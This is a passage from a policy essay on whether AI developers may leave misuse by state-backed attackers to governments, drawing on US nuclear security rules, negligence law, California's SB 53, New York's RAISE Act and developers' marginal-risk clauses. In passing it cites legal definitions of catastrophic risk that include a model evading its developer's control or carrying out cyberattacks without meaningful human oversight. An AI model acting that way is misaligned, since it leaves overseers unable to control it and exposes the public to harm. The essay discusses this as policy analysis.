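| Assault within the design basis threat | Defend the site and undergo mock attacks | Sets the threat, inspects, and can send help |
| Large fire or explosion, whatever the cause | Plan to fight the fire, keep the fuel cool and limit the release | Tries to prevent attacks that could cause one |
| Airliner flown into a new reactor | Assess the impact and reduce its effects as far as practical | Protects airports and airspace |
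| Any attack by an enemy of the United States | Nothing for that specific purpose | Provides military defence and internal security |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) will end the aircraft rule on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC issued *The Sunset Rule* in response to an executive order on energy regulation, and it now expects the aircraft rule's costs to outweigh its safety benefit. It argues that better airport and cockpit security has made an aircraft attack much less likely. It also argues that some newer reactors may not need the heavy containment that protects large ones, so making them resist an aircraft would cost more. A weaker building could equally be a reason to keep the rule, though the NRC replies that the newer designs are smaller and have more built-in safety.

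Two state agencies and an academic organisation were among the objectors, and the NRC has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes anything. The duty to plan for fires and explosions will remain either way, because the NRC considers those plans part of the legal minimum, whereas it always described the aircraft rule as an enhancement. A developer's voluntary measures against state-backed attackers would probably be just as easy to drop when they became expensive.

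In June 2006, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the NRC's environmental study of a spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California had to include terrorist attacks. The NRC had argued that the effects of terrorism were not "reasonably foreseeable" and so didn't belong in its environmental studies. It reissued the study, but left terrorism out of other recent studies outside that court's region. The ruling didn't concern foreign governments, but it treated counting an attack as separate from having to stop it.

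### Moving the line

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat as the standard plants must meet but drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant. Operators could choose to rely partly or entirely on police or other armed forces from outside the site.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that local police have other priorities and might arrive late, without the training or resources to fight modern terrorists. It also says the proposal would let operators accept a larger release of radioactivity than in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The proposal was probably still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described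 a different measure as the first major reactor rule the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order.

Even under this looser proposal, an operator would need the NRC's approval before relying solely on the police or other outside forces to handle an attack.

### What other countries do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments to divide the work in much the same way. Its main recommendations on protecting nuclear sites are in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, reports that governments generally treat these recommendations as more authoritative than the agency's other security guidance. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, the state should base its requirements on a threat assessment or a design basis threat, and the operator then designs its protection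 to match. Hiroshima for Peace notes that the state must also make sure operators' emergency plans account for what its response forces will do.

More detailed guidance from the IAEA has the state choose a level of capability above which it, and not the operator, is mainly responsible. The operator may still have to help protect the site or limit the consequences. The guidance also tells governments how to decide which attackers to leave out:

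- They shouldn't exclude an attacker because existing security would defeat him, since an operator might later remove that security.
- They should be cautious about excluding a highly capable attacker only because he seems to have no motive.
- They should record the reasons for each exclusion and reconsider it if new information affects those reasons.

An AI developer could follow this advice without any government's help. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that states were not making access to its model a priority. This excludes states based on their motive, an approach the IAEA treats with caution. Anthropic published the judgment, so outsiders can at least ask whether it still holds.

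Countries also differ in who supplies the armed guards. In Britain, the state stations a specialist police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, at civil nuclear sites, while American plants use private guards.

### Does the precedent carry over to AI?

The nuclear rules give good support to one claim developers make, that nobody should require a private company to defeat a government. Siegel's demand would have made the power company prove that its reactors could survive any Cuban weapon for four decades. A developer that had to prove no intelligence service would ever get past its classifiers would be in the same position and would probably never release anything.

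The nuclear precedent is weaker on who decides which attackers an operator must stop. The AEC, not Florida Power & Light, decided that the utility did not have to defend against Cuba, and it did so after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Congress later intervened when it thought the threat definition needed revising. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded more insiders from its security standard in May 2025 by revising its own policy.

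The state also knows more about attackers than a power company does, but its advantage over an AI developer is only partial. Intelligence agencies are better at judging whether a foreign government wants a biological weapon, while the developer can see what people ask its model to do. Anthropic's staff, for example, noticed the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Developers are the most likely to find state-backed users, and a rule that excused them from looking would lose that advantage.

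The most important difference is that attackers target a reactor itself but use an AI model as a tool to harm others. Section 50.13 concerns attacks "directed against the facility". A weapons programme that asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't attacking the developer, and its victims may live anywhere. Nuclear material that a weapon-maker needs is a closer comparison, and the law gives companies more responsibility for protecting it. In *Siegel* the court said that Congress had wanted private companies to keep nuclear materials secure against loss or diversion, and to deny them to people disloyal to the United States. The design basis threat covers theft of such material as well as sabotage. The 2026 proposal relaxes many other requirements but tightens the protection of a type of uranium fuel that could help terrorists build a weapon.

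Theft of a model's weights fits the nuclear precedent better, because a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company's computers is attacking a particular site. A developer that copied nuclear practice would still have to plan for theft it couldn't prevent, for instance by deciding in advance whom to warn.

The armed forces would defend Florida against an attack whether or not it had a reactor, because it is American territory. But no army blocks a foreign laboratory's access to a chatbot, and the laboratory may work in secret for years. The AEC justified excluding enemy attacks partly by saying that the whole nation shared the risk. People in other countries who might die in an epidemic are not part of that arrangement, and the government that licensed the model might have no duty to protect them.

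A developer also needs a permanent exclusion less than a power company does. A power company can't move a reactor or easily rebuild it when relations with a neighbouring country get worse. A developer that still runs its model on its own servers can close accounts, tighten its classifiers or withdraw a feature within days, so it can respond to a threat it couldn't have predicted at release.

The AEC's worry about secrecy applies to AI at least as well as it did to reactors. A weapons laboratory might learn where to start from a detailed public estimate of how a model would help it. The NRC now keeps the details of its imagined attackers classified and still makes operators defend against them. To avoid this problem, a developer could similarly give its analysis of state-backed attackers to officials with the right clearance, and publish only how much that analysis affected the decision to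 release.

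## When may a developer leave excluded attackers to governments?

American power companies can leave enemy attacks to the armed forces because a regulator publicly decided that they could. AI developers have no such decision to cite, but they can still argue that state-backed attackers are a problem for governments. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments have intelligence services, sanctions, deterrence and armed force, and companies don't.
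2. The strongest state attackers can defeat any defence that a company could build alone.
3. When a state does harm with a model, the harm is the state's own choice.
4. A company that had to answer for everything governments do with its products could release almost nothing.

These premises are largely true, but they don't establish that a developer can leave harm by states out of its release decisions.

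### Dividing up moral work

Philosophers call the idea behind this argument the division of moral labour. People can sometimes achieve a moral goal better if they take on different duties. A lawyer, for example, argues for her client and leaves fair verdicts to the legal system. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, asks whether scientists may similarly leave regulators to think about how others will use their discoveries.

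Douglas sees advantages in this. Scientists and regulators don't both have to assess the same risk, each task goes to whoever can do it best, and one agency can assess a whole type of research at once. The same advantages apply to AI. An intelligence agency could study a foreign weapons programme once, using sources that no company has, and every developer could use the results.

But Douglas rejects the conclusion that scientists may ignore misuse. He argues that they can leave it to regulators only if regulators are assessing it, and in 2014 he thought many weren't. Research ethics committees, for instance, generally looked at how scientists did their work and not at how others might misuse the results. He also argues that even with good regulators, scientists should make at least a quick check when there is a clear and severe risk, because such cases are rare and the check takes little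 effort.

Douglas was writing about individual researchers and research groups, and a large AI company has the resources to do much more than a quick check. It also can't easily claim that the risk is unclear when it has found that risk in its own tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Sanctions can make a weapons programme more expensive, but they can't undo the progress if a model has already saved it a year of work. A developer can prevent that by refusing to help, though it has no power to punish or deter the government that asked. The better placed another government is to deal with the programme, the more the developer should want its advice. Douglas suggests an agency that scientists could consult about how others are likely to use their discoveries. A similar agency could advise AI developers, who would still have to weigh its advice when deciding on a release.

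### What companies can't prevent

The claim that companies can't hold off the strongest states comes mainly from work on the theft of model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack the weights. In the top tier of its scale of attackers, an operation has roughly the capability of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of publicly known methods and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for Security Level 5, the level that could plausibly stop such operations.

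Other people come close to saying that companies can't reach this level alone, though the abstract of the RAND report doesn't say so. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most AI labs at Level 2 or 3. It estimates that Level 5 could take five years of research and calls government involvement "likely necessary", though with risks of its own. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, gives a similar estimate of the labs' current levels but notes that companies don't publish this information. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, some of the people behind the RAND report have proposed a national programme to reach Level 5.

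This is good evidence that a developer needs a government's help against the most determined thieves, but weaker evidence that the developer's own security makes no difference. Even a powerful state can run only a few top-priority operations at a time, so a developer that forces a thief to mount one has probably kept out most other thieves.

The evidence is also about theft, but most users can open an account instead of stealing a hosted model. A chemical supplier can refuse to ship the ingredients for nerve agents even if it can't stop a foreign government from making them. Douglas gives similar examples of companies that make weapon components, or cleaning products that criminals can turn into drugs. He thinks most people would expect these companies to consider misuse, although none of them could stop a determined criminal.

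A developer is in a harder position than the chemical supplier because state-backed customers can hide who they are, but it can still withhold a dangerous ability from everyone it hasn't vetted.

A developer has to count only the harm that its release adds, so it wouldn't have to answer for everything that states do. General-purpose tools still raise a problem, because a model that helps every office also helps the offices of a weapons programme, whose staff might use it to write emails or organise travel. A developer could not trace every such contribution, so it needs some rule for ignoring trivial help, such as counting only expert help that contributes materially to a very large harm. Such a rule would depend on the kind of help, so it wouldn't exclude governments as a class.

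### When somebody else chooses the harm

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that if someone freely and deliberately does harm, we don't normally say that an earlier person caused it, even if that person's conduct made it possible. But they recognised that giving someone an opportunity to do harm can be a separate ground of responsibility. If a decorator goes out and leaves a client's front door unlocked, and a thief steals the silver, the client may reasonably blame the decorator as well as the thief.

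Arms makers sometimes make a similar argument, that they don't intend anyone to misuse their weapons and aren't directly responsible when someone does. Douglas accepts that these facts may weaken an arms maker's duty to consider misuse, but not that they remove it. His point is about what the company should consider before it sells, and a developer deciding on a release faces the same question.

The developer isn't necessarily an accomplice, because complicity usually requires knowing help, and a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people doesn't know which of them work for weapons programmes. It would be much closer to complicity if it found such users and left their accounts open. But a developer can have good reason to count a harm in deciding whether to deploy, even if it would not be complicit in that harm.

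#### The American law of negligence

American courts have dealt with this problem in suits over crimes by third parties. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many judges consult, is fairly favourable to victims. Under section 19, conduct can lack reasonable care if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else (quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky 2009). When an independent act contributes to the harm, section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

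If a door is locked to keep thieves out, the risk of theft is what makes leaving it open careless. A Colorado appeals court reasoned this way in a rescuer's suit against a taxi company, as the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) later recounted. The appeals court noted that even a deliberate crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks the defendant should have foreseen.

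The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement* goes too far. They argue that its sections together create a general liability for carelessly enabling other people's wrongs, whereas courts hold such remote defendants liable only on limited grounds.

New York's highest court was more cautious in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), a case against handgun makers over shootings. A federal appeals court had asked it whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing their guns, and whether damages could be divided among the makers by market share. According to the judgment, as published by the legal database Justia, the plaintiffs argued that the makers could control how their guns were marketed and distributed, but the court answered no to both questions.

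The court started from the rule that a defendant generally has no duty to control other people to stop them harming others. It also said the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much negligently marketed guns had increased the danger to them, compared with the danger from all the guns in society. The court in *Duquin v. Chameli* (CounselStack) later quoted that passage and used the same reasoning to dismiss a claim against Wal-Mart over a paintball gun.

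An AI developer could cite *Hamilton* in its favour, but its position differs from a gun maker's in at least one important way. A gun maker usually sells to distributors and loses track of the gun, while the developer of a hosted model handles every request and can refuse any of them. In New York, a relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer can create a duty, as New York State Courts' *Williams v Beemiller, Inc* explains. In that case, an appeals court refused to dismiss a shooting victim's suit against a gun's manufacturer, distributor and resellers, but didn't decide who was liable. The suit included claims that the defendants had intentionally broken gun laws, the New York Appellate Digest (2013) reports.

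Congress went further than the New York courts in protecting gun companies. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns, though it has exceptions, such as for sellers who knowingly break laws on gun sales. As with the nuclear rule on enemy attack, a public body, not the companies, granted the protection.

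These cases concern whether victims can sue, a narrower question than whether a company should consider them. A court may refuse to recognise a duty because it thinks lawmakers are better suited to the problem, as another New York court said when it rejected a public nuisance case against gun companies. The deaths are equally serious whether or not the victims' families can recover damages.

### What California and New York count

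California and New York have both defined which AI harms developers must assess, California in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York in the RAISE Act. New York's governor signed a first version of the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced New York's own definition of the harm with California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

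Both laws now define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
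- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Neither definition exempts harm by foreign states. The exemptions cover information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, harm to which the model didn't materially contribute, and lawful activity by the US federal government. If a foreign laboratory uses a model's expert help to make a pathogen that kills thousands, the harm falls within the definition even if the laboratory's government chose to release the pathogen. The definition also covers a developer's "storage" of a model, so it seems to include harm a state causes with stolen weights.

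Many state cyberattacks will fall outside it for a different reason. A court might well find that the few decisions people made in the Claude Code espionage campaign amounted to meaningful human oversight. Attacks by a criminal gang that worked the same way would fall outside it too, so the law doesn't treat states differently here.

New York's first version dealt with intervening wrongdoers directly. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if it passed three tests:

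- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The second test might have excluded many state-backed attackers, because a government's biological attack can be foreseeable without being probable. But the first version also banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required protections against misuse "including by sophisticated actors". The final text, published by the New York State Senate, omits the three tests and both of those requirements. It therefore counts harm by states more clearly than the first version did but requires less of developers.

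The final text still lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The developer could blame a foreign government in court, but the danger would still fall within the definition of catastrophic risk.

Under both laws, large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, including how they review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model. They set their own thresholds, so a company could still write one that mentions only novices. But it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tested its model only with novices and then announced that catastrophic risk was low might violate this rule, because the legal definition of the risk covers misuse by states. Neither law lets victims sue under it, and fines for a first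 violation are capped at $1 million.

### Four conditions for relying on a government

A developer is justified in leaving some harm to a government if the government's action will actually reduce that harm. This depends on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** The government knows about the particular risk, including what the model can do.
- **Ability.** It has the legal power and practical means to act.
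- **Acceptance.** It has agreed that dealing with this risk is its job.
- **Timing.** Its action comes before the harm.

A government must meet all four conditions to prevent the harm. An intelligence agency that has spotted a weapons programme may be unable to reach it. A ministry with every power it needs may assume that the developer is handling the problem, while the developer assumes that the ministry is. Acceptance is the easiest condition for a developer to check, because it can ask the government.

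The conditions also show how much harm a developer can subtract. Let *k* be the chance that the government knows, *a* the chance that it can act if it knows, *c* the chance that it has also accepted the task, and *t* the chance that it would then act in time. If success prevents the harm completely, the harm left over is:

$$R_{\text{left}} = R_{\text{state}}\,(1 - k\,a\,c\,t)$$

In the earlier example, state-backed attackers added 6 expected deaths a year, novices added 0.5, and the limit was 5. Suppose *k* is 0.9, *a* is 0.8, *c* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.6. The government then prevents about 22 per cent of the harm from state-backed attackers, which leaves 4.7 deaths a year from them and 5.2 in total. This is still over the limit, even though each of the four conditions is at least 50 per cent likely. To bring the total down to 5, the government would have to prevent a quarter of the harm from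 state-backed attackers. If all four conditions were equally likely, the probability of each would have to be about 71 per cent.

The developer also should not subtract the effect of government action twice. If analysts arrived at 6 deaths a year by assuming that the threat of retaliation deters most governments from attacking, that figure already accounts for deterrence. Only government action beyond what the analysts assumed can reduce it further.

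California's and New York's laws only partly meet the conditions on knowledge and timing. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, but most kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. Theft of the weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that catches a state-backed user before anyone gets hurt may therefore have no duty to report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some incident types to cases of actual harm when they amended the bill. The first version of New York's law would have required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

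### A pathogen and a power grid

In one hypothetical case, a foreign government has a secret programme to make a virus spread more easily. Its scientists pose as university researchers and use a released model to save a year of work. In another, a state-backed group uses a model to break into the networks of foreign electricity companies, intending to cut off the power during a future crisis. The developer's government is trying to protect people from both.

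| Condition | Secret virus programme | Intrusion into power companies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | May suspect the programme, but probably doesn't know that it uses the model | Can learn of it from the developer or the victims |
| Ability | Sanctions, sabotage or exposure, if it can find the laboratory | Can warn the companies and help them remove the intruders |
| Acceptance | General biodefence, but perhaps not the extra danger from one company's model | Likely, if a national cyber agency already defends such networks |
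| Timing | Possibly years before a release, but very little time after it | Enough if the group waits, too little if it strikes at once |

A developer would find it hard to justify relying on the government in the virus case. Because the programme is secret, the government may not find out until people are ill. The attackers would need years of work before releasing the virus, which would give the government time to act, but only if somebody told it what to look for. The developer could better justify relying on the government if it gave officials its assessment of the model before releasing it, and details of suspicious accounts afterwards. Until a government agrees to act on that information, the developer should count all the harm that the model adds.

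The developer has a better case for relying on the government when intruders target power companies. The intruders leave traces on networks that defenders can inspect, and removing the intruders before the crisis prevents the blackout. But Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, and a group that wanted to do immediate damage could have done it by then. In deciding whether to deploy, the developer could reasonably leave out part of the harm from slow intrusions, but little or none of the harm from fast ones.

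### When the feared user is the developer's own government

A developer may also worry that its own government would misuse a model, for example by building a prohibited weapon or breaking into the computers of domestic critics. The government might meet the conditions on knowledge, ability and timing, but it has no reason to accept the job of stopping itself, so the developer can't rely on it to do so.

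California and New York both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California legislators added this exemption by amendment, and the state's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. An unlawful federal programme would still count, but a developer may find it hard to tell whether a programme is lawful, because it may be secret and the government's lawyers will probably have approved it. California also protects certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Because of the exemption, an employee who was alarmed by lawful federal activity, and hadn't seen the developer break the law, would have to rely on other whistleblower protections.

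There is a reasonable argument for treating a developer's own government differently. Soldiers sometimes kill people lawfully and with good reason, and a company that counted every such death as misuse would be treating its country's defence as an attack. Elected officials usually have a better claim than a company to decide when force is justified. That claim is much weaker when a government acts outside the law or develops weapons it has promised never to make, such as biological weapons if it has joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

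If a government won't prevent its own misuse of AI, courts, legislators and official inspectors might. A developer could rely on them under the same four conditions, although secrecy makes the first difficult to meet, because a court can't review a programme it doesn't know about. The developer also has some control, because its government will often be a known customer with a contract. The developer can refuse particular uses or leave certain abilities out of the version it supplies, unless the law compels it to provide them.

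Neither state's exemption mentions allied governments, so misuse by them counts in the same way as misuse by hostile ones. The developer's government may know more about an ally's programmes and have more influence over them, but it may also keep quiet to protect the relationship. It could meet the conditions on knowledge, ability and timing without intending to act. Before subtracting any harm by an ally, the developer would need some sign that its government was willing to confront that ally about the harm.

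## Does it matter that rivals will offer the same capability?

Even if no government will stop a state-backed attacker, a developer may argue that releasing its model makes no difference to what he can do. If it withheld the model, he could open an account with a rival, download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy and run), or use a model his government trained. On this argument, he would do the same harm either way, so the developer need not count it when deciding whether to release.

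This argument works only if attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere just as soon. The espionage campaign of 2025 is some evidence against that. Chinese companies already offered capable models, some of them free to download, yet the state-sponsored group went to the trouble of using Claude, which Anthropic didn't offer in China. The group may have had other reasons, such as hiding where it worked from, but it probably thought Claude was better.

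### Marginal risk and its baseline

The developer is making a claim about marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model released and the risk without it, given what else is available:

$$M(B) = R(B + m) - R(B)$$

Here *B* is the baseline (the tools that attackers have anyway), *m* is the new model, and *R* is the expected harm per year. The uplift in Clymer and colleagues' example is the marginal risk when *B* contains no AI assistant. In Anthropic's May 2025 ASL-3 report, *B* was the set of tools available in 2023. A developer that cites its rivals' capabilities includes all their current models in *B*.

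In the earlier example, state-backed attackers added 6 expected deaths a year. Suppose they would cause 2 deaths a year without AI and 8 with the new model, and four rivals already sell comparable models.

| Baseline | Deaths a year without the new model | Deaths a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Tools of 2023 | 2.1 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Four rivals' current models | 8.3 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

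The same model is over the limit of 5 when measured against two of the baselines, but scores only 0.1 against the third. All three figures are correct for their baselines. The 6 is the danger the model would create by itself, and the 0.1 is how much the danger would change if this company alone withheld the model today. A developer that reports only "low marginal risk", without naming the baseline, could mean either.

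A baseline set by rivals' models also changes every time a rival releases something. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold for novel weapons still uses 2023 as its baseline, meaning what a team could do with only the best AI models of that year. A rival's release therefore can't make a dangerous model look harmless on that test.

### Five firms, each adding almost nothing

Suppose five firms finish comparable models in the same month. Releasing any one of them would raise the toll from 2 deaths a year to 8. Each further release would add 0.1, because an attacker who loses his account with one company can move to another. Every firm expects the other four to release, calculates that its own model will raise the toll from 8.3 to 8.4, and releases it.

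The toll rises by 6.4 deaths a year, which is over the limit, but the five firms' reports account for only 0.5 of that increase. Each firm can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have prevented 0.1 deaths a year, even though all five together could have prevented the full 6.4 by withholding theirs.

If the firms release one after another, the first adds 6 because no rival offers the capability yet, and only the other four can claim to add 0.1. The first firm can predict that rivals will catch up, but then it has to say when and count the harm until they do.

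Risk can also rise through many small steps. Suppose firms take turns releasing models, each release adds 0.3 deaths a year to what existing models make possible, and every firm follows a rule that permits a marginal risk of up to 0.5 deaths a year. After twenty releases, the toll has risen by 6 deaths a year and no firm has broken the rule. Firms that measured from a fixed baseline would have seen the rise pass 5 at the seventeenth release.

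### The clauses in developers' policies

Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve developer frameworks they studied use some form of this argument, measuring risk relative to competitors. The researchers think this could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

A footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the next rewrite of the policy, says that earlier versions always allowed for such changes, but accepts that Anthropic had let people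 believe it would pause alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, contained a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to remain more protective prevents two companies from citing each other to justify ever weaker safeguards. But a company could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than those of a very careless rival.

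#### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

The argument has a larger place in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite that separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic separated them on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

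The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because some risks from other systems can still be prevented. Nobody can now avoid the risk from an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but if a rival plans to release a model next spring, regulators or the rival itself could still prevent the risk it would pose.

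Anthropic has set conditions for using such an analysis. If it thinks the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that the industry's risk has become unacceptable, because they cover both overall and marginal risk.

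An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
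- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and faces a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He expects Anthropic would proceed in that case. Anthropic clarified in Version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. By July the policy included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this did not commit it to pausing.

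"Highly capable" refers to a model's ability to automate AI research, so a lead in biology or hacking doesn't trigger any promise to delay. But if the first situation arose, Anthropic would have to consider states, because the argument it recommends at that threshold covers users backed by the most powerful governments.

Part of that situation may already have arisen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the AI research threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if a model that does is imminent, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Companies guard their unreleased work, so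 such evidence will be scarce, and the promise to delay doesn't apply while it is uncertain how close competitors are. In a safety case, that uncertainty would count against the developer.

#### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The EU Code of Practice also allows comparisons, but its main test is whether the other model is safe. Its lighter procedure applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. With an exception for models on the market before the Code, the reference model must have gone through the full assessment and had its risks found acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to compare the two and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so a rival's recklessly released model wouldn't qualify.

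In METR's example framework, a model that qualifies no longer needs a full reassessment every six months, and the developer needn't give outside evaluators access to it. These exemptions are modest, and the developer still faces a limit on risk because the reference model had to meet one.

The Code comes closer to the rival argument in its security requirements, which exempt any model less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption is easier to defend than the other clauses, since a thief gains little by stealing a worse model than he can get for free. It also depends on a model that already exists rather than on a forecast about competitors.

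### How long does a capability stay exclusive?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed the best for long. An attacker who can't use one company's new model will therefore probably find a comparable one soon.

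The four-month lag is an average, though, and may not hold for the abilities that matter to a weapons programme. An open model could catch up at programming and still be a year behind at planning laboratory work. A state that needs the best available help and the developer both need to know how far behind the substitute is in the state's particular field.

Customers also seem to think the lead is worth paying for. Hürriyet Daily News reports that over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If ordinary customers pay extra for a newer model, a government with a weapons programme may also find it more useful, so the company selling it can't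 assume that its lead makes no difference to attackers.

In the five-firm example, suppose the first firm is four months ahead and the others would catch up whether or not it released its model. Its release adds 6 deaths a year for a third of a year, or 2 deaths, far more than the 0.1 attributable to it once the others had caught up. If it released a new model every four months, each as far ahead and as dangerous as the last, it would add 6 deaths a year indefinitely, even though each lead lasted only four months.

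A four-month lead, like early access, gives software companies time to repair flaws but is much too short to develop a new vaccine. DNA suppliers could still use it to improve how they screen orders, and intelligence agencies could learn what to look for. Where defenders need years, a few months of restraint delays the danger but does little to help them prepare. Defenders also benefit only if they know what is coming and use the time.

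Releasing a model may itself help rivals catch up sooner. They can train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation, which Anthropic calls a concern for more capable models. If a firm withheld its model, rivals might therefore take six months to catch up instead of four. Some of the substitutes a developer cites to show that its release made no difference may exist partly because of its earlier releases.

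### Does restraint achieve anything?

The case for deployment is strongest when an equally useful open-weight model is already available. Withholding a hosted model then protects almost nobody from a capable state and denies ordinary users its benefits. Withholding it may even make things worse, because the developer can watch for misuse on its own servers but can't see what a government does with a downloaded open-weight model.

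Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that a company at the front can make the others safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He now favours slowing down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that lack such measures.

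Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His examples, which thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include strict biology filters and delaying its Mythos model. Anthropic remained one of the leading companies afterwards, so a company can evidently show restraint without losing its influence.

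The two arguments for going ahead are also hard to reconcile. A developer that estimates its marginal risk at 0.1 assumes that its rivals will release the capability regardless of what it does, but when it claims that leading the field gives it influence, it assumes that they respond to its example. If they do respond, some might also hold back a model when it does, or a government might find it easier to require them to.

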